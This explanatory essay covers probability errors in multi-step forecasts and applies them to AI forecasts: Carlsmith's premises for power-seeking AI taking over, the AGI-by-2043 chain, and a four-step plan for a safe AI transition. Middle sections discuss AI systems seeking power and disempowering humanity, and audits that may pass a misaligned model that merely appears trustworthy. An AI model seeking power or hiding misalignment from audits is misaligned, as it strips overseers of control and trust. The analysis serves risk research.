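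Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people sometimes judge a combination more likely than one of its parts. This is called the conjunction fallacy, and it is an error however the parts are related. In their best-known example, they described Linda as a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

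Tversky and Kahneman tested whether some students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. Training in statistics helped more than the new wording. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities also made the mistake much less common.

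Experts made similar mistakes in their own field. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although adding a condition cannot raise the probability.

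Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to imagine how likely an effect B is given its cause A than how likely A and B are together. This would pull people's estimate of P(A and B) towards P(B | A). In another experiment that supports this, 58% of 115 students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When a new group of 90 was asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, 29% made the same error.

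These experiments don't always show that the combined estimate was too high, since the estimate for the single event may have been too low. For example, some students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America in 1983, while others gave 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The first group may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, they overlooked a way the flood could happen, which is the mistake Yudkowsky blamed for estimates that are too low.

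Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios can mislead planners, because a detailed story in which each step follows naturally from the last can seem more convincing than a short one, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true. People also tend to favour a plan's success, which takes one likely path, over its failure, which can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

### Experiments on correlation

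People often ignore how two things are related, even when they have full information about the relationship. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people at a laboratory in Bonn to estimate a hidden number from four computer messages, and paid them for accuracy. Half the participants saw four independent signals. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average is 7.75.

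The others saw four messages: the first signal, which was 12, and its average with each of the remaining three signals, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the computers had produced these messages and could work backwards to the original signals. Someone who ignored the overlap and averaged the messages would get 9.88, because the 12 is part of every message and would count too heavily. The median estimate in this group was 9.1, compared with 8 in the group that saw independent signals.

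The two groups' estimates differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds. People who saw overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average accuracy-based earnings. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 in the main experiment and 0.65 when they tripled the payments, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the error.

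Most people either corrected for the overlap almost fully or ignored it almost fully. They could usually do the arithmetic. The median score fell to zero when people saw only two messages, and rose to 0.25 when they saw more messages but the arithmetic stayed as simple. Most people also answered correctly after seeing both kinds of messages, which drew their attention to the difference.

The experiment concerned overlapping evidence, not the steps of a plan, so it doesn't directly show that people treat dependent steps as independent. Ignoring the overlap made estimates too high when the shared signal was high and too low when it was low. By contrast, when a plan needs every step to succeed and a common cause pushes every step the same way, ignoring the dependence always makes the estimate too low. Still, the experiment suggests that people may handle dependence between steps much better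 if someone points out the shared cause and keeps the problem small.

Forecasters who know that the steps are dependent still need to estimate how strongly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments comparing six ways of getting this estimate from people. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. Participants also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less.

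Direct questions also avoided the mathematically impossible answers that some of the other methods produced. Experts can easily give such answers by accident. For example, an expert who gives A an 80% chance and B a 50% chance might put the chance of B given A at 70%. It can't be more than 62.5%, because B would otherwise happen more than half the time.

The earlier formula for correlation then gives the joint probability. For example, if two steps each have a 50% chance of success and their correlation is 0.4, both succeed 35% of the time, and the second has a 70% chance once the first has succeeded. For a longer plan, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine the joint probability, as the uncertain budget example showed.

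Winkler and Clemen found in *Multiple Methods* (2004) that averaging correlation estimates from several experts or several methods improved accuracy, although each additional expert or method helped less than the one before. Other researchers found that experts who judge single quantities well don't necessarily judge dependence well, so someone choosing experts for this task should test them on dependence specifically.

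### Which errors raise an estimate and which lower it

The table compares a goal that needs every step with one that needs only one of several routes.

| Error | Goal that needs every step | Goal that needs one route |
|---|---|---|
| Treating steps or routes as independent when they tend to succeed together | Too low | Too high |
| Moving probabilities towards 50% | Too low if the steps are likely | Too high if the routes are unlikely |
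| Overlooking another way to reach the goal | Too low | Too low |
| Overlooking something the goal requires | Too high | Too high |
| Starting from the probability of one step or route and adjusting too little | Too high | Too low |

A list of stages can correct some of these errors and introduce others. Kaufman valued it because it makes people think through the steps, which helps counter the tendency to plan as if nothing will go wrong. It is useful to someone who would otherwise forget a necessary step or judge the plan by how good its story sounds. It can make a forecast worse if the forecaster already knows the steps and gives each one too low a probability.

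### Does decomposition improve forecasts?

The best direct evidence concerns quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people either to guess a quantity directly or to estimate its parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The participants made 1,078 estimates in total across ten quantities. The table shows how far off the average estimate was for five of the quantities, where 2 means it was twice or half the correct answer.

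| Quantity (United States) | Correct answer | Error when guessing directly | Error when estimating parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating the parts was more accurate than estimating the whole for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, where people had little idea of the answer. The median error for these six fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8. For the four small quantities, it rose from about 3 to about 10. Splitting up the question about Argentine immigrants worked badly because people were as unsure about each part as about the whole, so it only gave them more chances to be wrong.

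MacGregor and Armstrong recommend estimating a quantity in parts only when it is extreme and very uncertain. They mention that an extreme value can be tiny, such as the chance of dying of botulism next year, but they didn't test any probabilities. If their rule applies to probabilities, it would mean estimating very rare events in stages and directly judging something like Trump's nomination, which Silver later thought should have had a 10 or 15% chance.

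They also warn about errors in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter by MacGregor, likewise describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. Such errors can distort the combined estimate even if the steps are independent, as when a forecaster who dislikes a candidate underestimates the candidate's chances at every stage. Asking a different person to judge each stage might reduce this problem, unless they all share the same view of the candidate.

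There is much less evidence on probabilities. By 2006, only a few studies had compared any kind of decomposed forecast with forecasts from a control group that judged the whole question directly. Some found an improvement, but they involved tasks such as extending a sales trend, where people estimated the seasonal pattern separately from long-term growth. Researchers also warned that decomposition could make forecasts worse if the parts were less familiar than the whole, or if people became tired of making so many judgments.

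A fair test would also have to control for effort. People who work through a list of stages usually think about the question for longer, and the extra time may improve their forecasts whatever method they use. In one proposal on a forecasting forum, four forecasters would get 20 minutes per question and be told at random whether to multiply stages or use another method. Together they could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours, but with about 35 per method, only a large difference in accuracy would be clear.

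## Forecasts about AI built as chains of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI.

The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

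| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
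| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the 5%, because a takeover could happen even if not all six premises were true. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

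He didn't put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

Raising the product to 10% through one premise alone would have taken a large change. Premise 5, for instance, would have had to rise from 40% to 78%. But raising premises 3 and 5 to 50% and premise 4 to 81% also brings the product to 10%. A modest change of outlook can therefore double the product if it affects several premises.

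### Drivers that several premises share

Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, but these incentives also affect premises 3 and 4. If a system could be very profitable, developers may find it attractive even when they are unsure that it is safe. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to deploy such systems first and put pressure on the others to follow.

His appendix shows how much weight he gave this link. In it, he shortened the argument to three premises by dropping incentives, and lowered premise 3 from 40% to 35%. Since he thought strong incentives were 80% likely, this implies premise 3 has only about a 15% chance without them. The shorter version also gave about 5%.

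Sudden gains in AI capabilities would affect both premises 4 and 5. People would have less time to learn from small accidents before a large one and less time to regain control afterwards. Systems that were slightly ahead would also have a larger advantage over everyone else.

A forecaster can easily allow for such a driver at each premise and still get the conditional probability wrong. Suppose sudden gains are 50% likely. If they happen, premise 4 has a 90% chance and premise 5 a 70% chance. If progress is gradual, the chances are 40% and 10%. Averaging gives 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5, the same as Carlsmith's figures. But if premise 4 comes true, the probability of sudden gains rises to 69%, so premise 5 should be 52%. That would raise the final product from 5.1% to 6.6%.

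If premise 4 came true, it could also make premise 5 less likely by provoking a response. Carlsmith thought a frightening failure might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in the use of nuclear power. But such a failure would also be evidence that people had ignored earlier warnings, which makes premise 5 more likely, so a forecaster has to decide which effect is stronger.

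### Four sets of answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people whose earlier predictions were unusually accurate) to review the report. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and could revise their answers until May 2023. The company reported the median answer to each question.

Two other reviewers were far more pessimistic. One was the forecaster Eli Lifland. The other was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave his figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

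| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
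| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice the 21% implied by Carlsmith's. But given those three, they put the chance that the other three are also true at 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

Premise 5 produced the widest disagreement. Soares gave it 95% because he thought few systems would be capable of doing $1 trillion of damage but not of killing everyone. He thought AI might improve so quickly that it would spend little time in that range. For him, premises 4 and 5 were nearly a single step. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, and told Soares that he was thinking of raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between the two.

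They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning and predicted that governments would not even stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but replied that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination.

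The superforecasters' 40% for premise 6 is harder to interpret, because Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, to which a good forecasting record is less relevant. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that all six premises were true was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This could happen even if each forecaster's estimates were consistent. Suppose three reviewers judge two premises. The first gives them 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the reviewers' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

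The superforecasters also answered two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six premises.

The extra 130 years could explain this difference. If AGI arrived in 2050, a deadline of 2200 would leave 150 years for a catastrophe, while a deadline of 2070 would leave only 20. The separate questions also allow for catastrophes outside the six premises. But they cover only futures with AGI by 2070, which the superforecasters thought half as likely as APS systems by that date. The answers therefore can't show how much, if at all, splitting the question into six premises lowered the estimate. A fair test would use the same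 event and date for both methods.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures than his, and the superforecasters' written arguments did not persuade him. He was also unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Whether catastrophe or survival needs every step

Soares suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. If each premise has a probability near 50%, multiplying them gives about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these.

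Soares tested this on his own estimates. His quick estimates for the three-premise version gave 77%, which he thought was a little too low, and his estimates for the six premises gave 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his answer by about eight points. But his answer was still 64 points above Carlsmith's when both used the same six premises, so most of their disagreement was about AI and how people would respond to it rather than the number of premises.

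He also objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs every step. Carlsmith had tried to correct for framing by also writing the argument in positive terms, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But in that version humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. Giving each premise about a 50% chance of failing produces a 98% chance of survival, so the positive version has the same bias towards survival.

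Soares treats survival as the outcome with many requirements. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy problem. If survival is certain with all three and has a 25% chance otherwise, the overall chance is 42%, almost twice Soares's figure.

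Both descriptions can be partly right, because there may be many easy ways to satisfy a required step. Premise 4, for example, requires only some of the world's developers to deploy dangerous systems. Lifland similarly objected that Carlsmith's wording encouraged readers to ask whether one particular AI system would take over, when they should ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities may be correct for some premises, even if they sound overconfident.

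Suppose 20 developers each have a 10% chance of deploying a system that does enormous damage. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer does so is 88%. A reader who thinks of only one developer may estimate it at 10%.

The answer is less extreme if the developers' chances of failure share a common cause. Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each developer has a 1% chance of failure if it is easy and a 19% chance if it is hard. Each developer's average chance of failure is still 10%, but the chance of at least one failure is 58%. Good safety methods that every developer can use would help for the same reason.

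Carlsmith agreed that his report could have emphasized more whether any developer would deploy such a system. But he thought asking whether humanity reaches a good long-term state was too broad, since the answer also depends on human misuse of AI and on risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those other risks were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

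In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith also argued that the number of premises should depend on the subject. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery, then encounter a shark and be struck by lightning is predicting several things. When one underlying factor connects the premises, he would make that factor a premise too. The possible factors he suggested were very fast AI progress and general incompetence in governments and other institutions.

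He saw no physical reason why AI safety should be easier or harder if powerful AI arrives sooner. A forecaster's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how hard safety will be could still be connected, as with the team whose success rate is unknown, because both might depend on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

### Averaging forecasters who disagree

The order of averaging and multiplying can matter as much as the premises. Suppose one reviewer gives four premises 90% each and another gives them 30% each. The first reviewer's product is 66% and the second's is 0.8%, so the average of the products is 33%. Averaging the two reviewers' answers to each premise first gives 60% per premise, and the product is then 13%.

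The 33% is correct if one reviewer is right about every premise and each reviewer is equally likely to be the one. The 13% is correct if the two are equally likely to be right about each premise, independently of the other premises. People who disagree about AI often do so for reasons that affect several premises, such as how fast they expect progress to be, and in those cases the first assumption is closer to the truth.

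A simulation can hide this choice in its sampling method. If it draws each premise's probability separately from the reviewers' answers, it will often combine one reviewer's optimism with the other's pessimism, and the results will have an average of 13% and a median of only 7%. If it draws all of one reviewer's answers together, the average will be 33%. When Carlsmith sampled from ranges for his own premises, the span of results narrowed somewhat, but he noted that this method missed some correlations.

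For the four sets of answers in the table above, the average of the products is 26%, while the product of the averages is 14%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk, because the four sets are not a representative sample, one of them is a group median, and two-thirds of the 26% comes from Soares alone. But they show that, with real answers, averaging before multiplying instead of after can make about a twofold difference. Someone who combines forecasts should therefore keep each person's answers together, then decide how much weight to give that person's view as a whole.

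### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used a longer chain. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at from about 10% to about 45%.

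Transformative AGI, as they define it, must do nearly all valuable human work for less than about $25 an hour, and people must be using it on a large scale. Each probability is again conditional on success at the earlier steps.

| Step (by 2043) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
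| Companies produce cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. For the product to reach even 10%, the probabilities would have to average about 79%. They considered whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or used probabilities that were not fully conditional, and concluded that they had done neither.

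They said they had allowed for other routes to AGI by keeping the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI. Their one firm assumption was that AGI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips, because they thought a new technology had less than a 1% chance of replacing them in time.

They had changed their conditional probabilities in both directions. They expected that in a world close to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster, but governments would be more likely to regulate AI. They also thought a country that feared being left behind might be more likely to go to war, so they raised the chance of a severe war to 40%. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, which makes the overall chance of avoiding that delay the 70% in the table.

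Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handled one common cause particularly well. They gave a 51% chance that the world would make enough chips and a 57% chance that it would build enough power plants. Both depend on how much computing power AGI needs, so they listed seven possible levels, multiplied the two chances at each level and averaged the results. This gives a 46% chance of both, while multiplying 51% by 57% would give 29%.

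They accounted less fully for the link between cost and production. If AGI is cheap to run, it probably needs little computing power, and therefore fewer chips. They assumed fairly low computing needs when estimating production, but gave equal weight to seven levels of need, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion. If success at the cost step ruled out the three highest levels, the chance of producing enough chips would rise from 46% to 79%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%.

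The speed of progress is a broader common cause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years of that period, so even a short delay could push it past 2043. Faster progress would leave less time for a war, pandemic or depression to interfere, and more time to recover from one.

Multiplying their five probabilities of avoiding derailment gives a 38% chance that nothing stops progress. If the risks were spread evenly over 20 years and AGI took only ten, the chance would be 61%. Someone who becomes more optimistic about the algorithms should therefore also become more optimistic about the last five steps, because earlier AGI leaves less time for derailment.

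### The forecast in late 2026

Nobody can say whether the forecast was right for another 16 years, but there is already evidence about some of the steps. Its definition of transformative AGI leaves room for a great deal of progress that wouldn't qualify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that AI as intelligent as people would not count if it was too expensive for most work, and they expected amazing advances before 2043.

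The second step, faster learning, now looks much more likely than 40%, at least for work on a computer. The paper argued that people need 20 or 30 years to learn complex jobs, mostly through one experience after another, and that AI might need as long without a new training method. But METR's tests indicate that recent models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Those models did not exist when the paper came out three and a half years ago, so developers have evidently found ways to train models much faster than people learn. The evidence is weaker for work that requires judgment, and it doesn't cover physical work.

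The cost step also looks more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AGI needing as much computing power as a human brain would cost at least $250,000 an hour to run on 2023 chips. They gave equal weight to ten possible levels of computing power an AGI might need, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's to that of 100,000 brains or more.

As a rough check, METR runs an agent six times on each of 228 tasks, for a total of 1,368 runs. At $250,000 an hour, even six-minute runs would cost $34 million for each model, more than a nonprofit that tests dozens of models could plausibly spend. Current models must therefore do long software tasks with far less computing power than that estimate for the brain. AGI that could do nearly every job might still need more.

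War has not derailed AI progress so far. Forecasters cited in the paper gave a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025, and it did not. These outcomes are weak evidence about the 70% estimate, because if a 30% risk of derailment is spread evenly over 20 years, there is about a 94% chance of no derailment in the first three and a half.

A reader can update the chain by changing one step at a time. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it and leaves every other figure as published.

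| Change | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Both software steps are certain to succeed | 1.7% |
| AGI needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computing power | 7.6% |
| The three highest levels of chip production are unnecessary | 13% |

These are suppositions, since no AI can yet do nearly all human work, but they show why the original product is so sensitive to dependence between the steps. Success in software raises the product only to 1.7% if the other steps stay the same. The product reaches 13% if AGI also needs little computing power, which would make it cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips and power plants required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought any estimate above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities.

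The figures for robots and the five possible derailments still limit the answer to 23%, however well the software and hardware steps go. Fast progress would also raise that limit. With the 61% chance of avoiding derailment over ten years, the limit would be 37%, and it would be higher if advanced AI helped engineers build better robots.

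## Shared drivers in plans for a safe AI transition

Carlsmith's premises describe how an AI transition could go wrong. A plan for getting through one safely also has steps, and several recent proposals fit together into a plan with four:

1. Developers align the AI systems that do research well enough to trust their work.
2. Those systems speed up research on AI safety.
3. The developers take as long as that research needs before they build much more capable systems.
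4. Rival developers and states do the same.

A few conditions, such as how fast AI improves, affect all four steps of the plan, and the same condition can help one step while harming another. A forecaster who ignored these shared conditions, gave each step a 60% chance, and treated the steps as independent would give the plan a 13% chance.

### Where the steps come from

For the first step, researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025 auditing a system during training with many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would stop when the system appeared well aligned, or change plans if they kept failing in the same way.

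Retrying makes it likely that some version will eventually pass the audits, but not that this version is aligned. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned systems and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned system, 91% of the systems that pass are aligned. If alignment is harder and only 5% of attempts succeed, 34% of the systems that pass are aligned. Any blind spot in the audits also persists across attempts.

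The best evidence for the second step comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

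The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

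Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold speed-up in progress implies a larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress depends partly on computing power, which did not grow faster, so algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

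METR measured progress in capabilities, but the plan needs faster safety research. If safety research depends on experiments as much as capabilities research does, making its researchers ten times as fast would produce results only about three times as fast, roughly matching the speed-up in algorithmic progress. There is also reason to expect AI to help less with safety research, because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and models do worse on some work that requires judgment.

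Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote two essays on the third step. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and let the government pace the most advanced systems.

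How long developers can wait depends partly on politics. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by the political will they require in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025):

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race | About a decade |
| B | The US government makes a longer American lead a top security priority | One to three years |
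| C | The leading company is willing to spend much of its lead on safety, with little help from government | Some months |
| D | The leading company is unwilling, but a small group of its staff takes the risk seriously | Little or none beyond the company's normal schedule |

Political will is a common cause in this scheme. When it is strong, developers get more time and their rivals are more likely to be bound by the same rules. A forecaster who estimates those two steps separately could easily assume the extra time of Plan A under the political conditions of Plan D.

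The time available may also be shorter than people expected in 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could have missed the acceleration, because some of the strongest evidence comes from models Anthropic had not released.

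The fourth step is the least secure. Amodei's September essay called for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, but American politicians do not yet agree on slowing American companies. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson responded in television interviews that weekend by opposing a moratorium, warning about China, and saying the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe.

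### Conditions that help or harm several steps

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists four things that the worst risks depend on: the rate of progress, technical methods for reducing risk, the decisions of governments and societies, and global coordination. These overlap with the four steps and affect one another.

A slower pace of AI development could help with every step. Researchers would have longer to find the faults in one generation of systems before the next arrives, and companies would feel less pressure to skip checks. Legislators would also have more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

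METR's study is direct evidence about the pace at one company, but nobody has measured how much a slower pace would improve the chance of success at any step. The argument for a slower pace is strongest for work that AI can't speed up. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, researchers do the same amount of safety work per generation of models, but a treaty that takes two years to negotiate has to cover twice as much progress.

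The difficulty of alignment also affects every step. If alignment is easy, developers' early attempts are more likely to succeed, AI helpers can do more of the safety work, and a delay of a few months may be enough. One company might choose to wait that long and ask its rivals to do the same. If alignment takes many years, no company can wait that long alone.

People disagree widely about which of these is true. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The difficulty may already be fixed, like the unknown success rate of a new team, but early results are evidence about it.

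The low risk from current models is only limited evidence that developers will recognise when they need to slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

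Competent government would help mainly with the last two steps. Officials probably need to be able to judge whether a model is dangerous, both to require a company to wait and to check whether a foreign rival is keeping an agreement. This is a plausible reason to expect the two steps to succeed or fail together, although the evidence so far is more about willingness than ability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

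Trustworthy AI helpers differ from the other drivers because the plan itself produces them. If developers align a system that does research, they can use it to audit its successors, look for security flaws and design ways to verify a treaty. If it only appears trustworthy, they may still use it for the same tasks, and its faults could then spoil each of them.

As with the sponsor in the shared-economy example, the best step to fund depends on how the steps are linked. If the plan has a 33% chance of success, guaranteeing the first step raises that to 38% when the steps are linked only by a shared pace, and to 55% when success at the first step directly improves the chances of the later ones. METR's study supports the claim that AI helpers can speed up research, but not yet that they can help governments reach or enforce agreements.

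### One report, several forecasts

A single finding can change estimates for several steps. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the findings of METR's study were strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner. He also thought they were moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

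Earlier automation leaves less time to prepare, and continued acceleration leaves less time to correct mistakes once automation arrives. The same evidence bears on both, so a forecaster who shortened the timeline but left the chance of an acceleration unchanged would only partly account for it.

Davidson reached the second answer by breaking the feedback loop into three links. More capable models do more research work, this work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the other two are slightly stronger. But he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the acceleration.

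His estimates for the links depend on one another because METR observed something close to their combined effect. If AI did little of the extra work, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. Lowering the estimate for one link therefore means raising another. A forecaster who was cautious about each link separately would get a combined estimate below what METR measured.

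### Links that work against the plan

A slowdown gives safety researchers time, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. If the leading developer waits alone, more companies and states may be able to build dangerous systems by the time the safety work is ready, and all of them would have to be careful. A large lead can make the fourth step easier because fewer others have to cooperate.

The strength of this link depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the lead. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years that safety work may need. Amodei agrees that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Both positions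 could be right, since a lead long enough for a few months of caution may not be long enough for five years.

Leading the race has a similar double effect. Amodei says that a successful company can lead competitors to adopt better safety practices, because they want to hire the same people. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race on capabilities as well as safety, which is a bad trade if the safety practices are inadequate.

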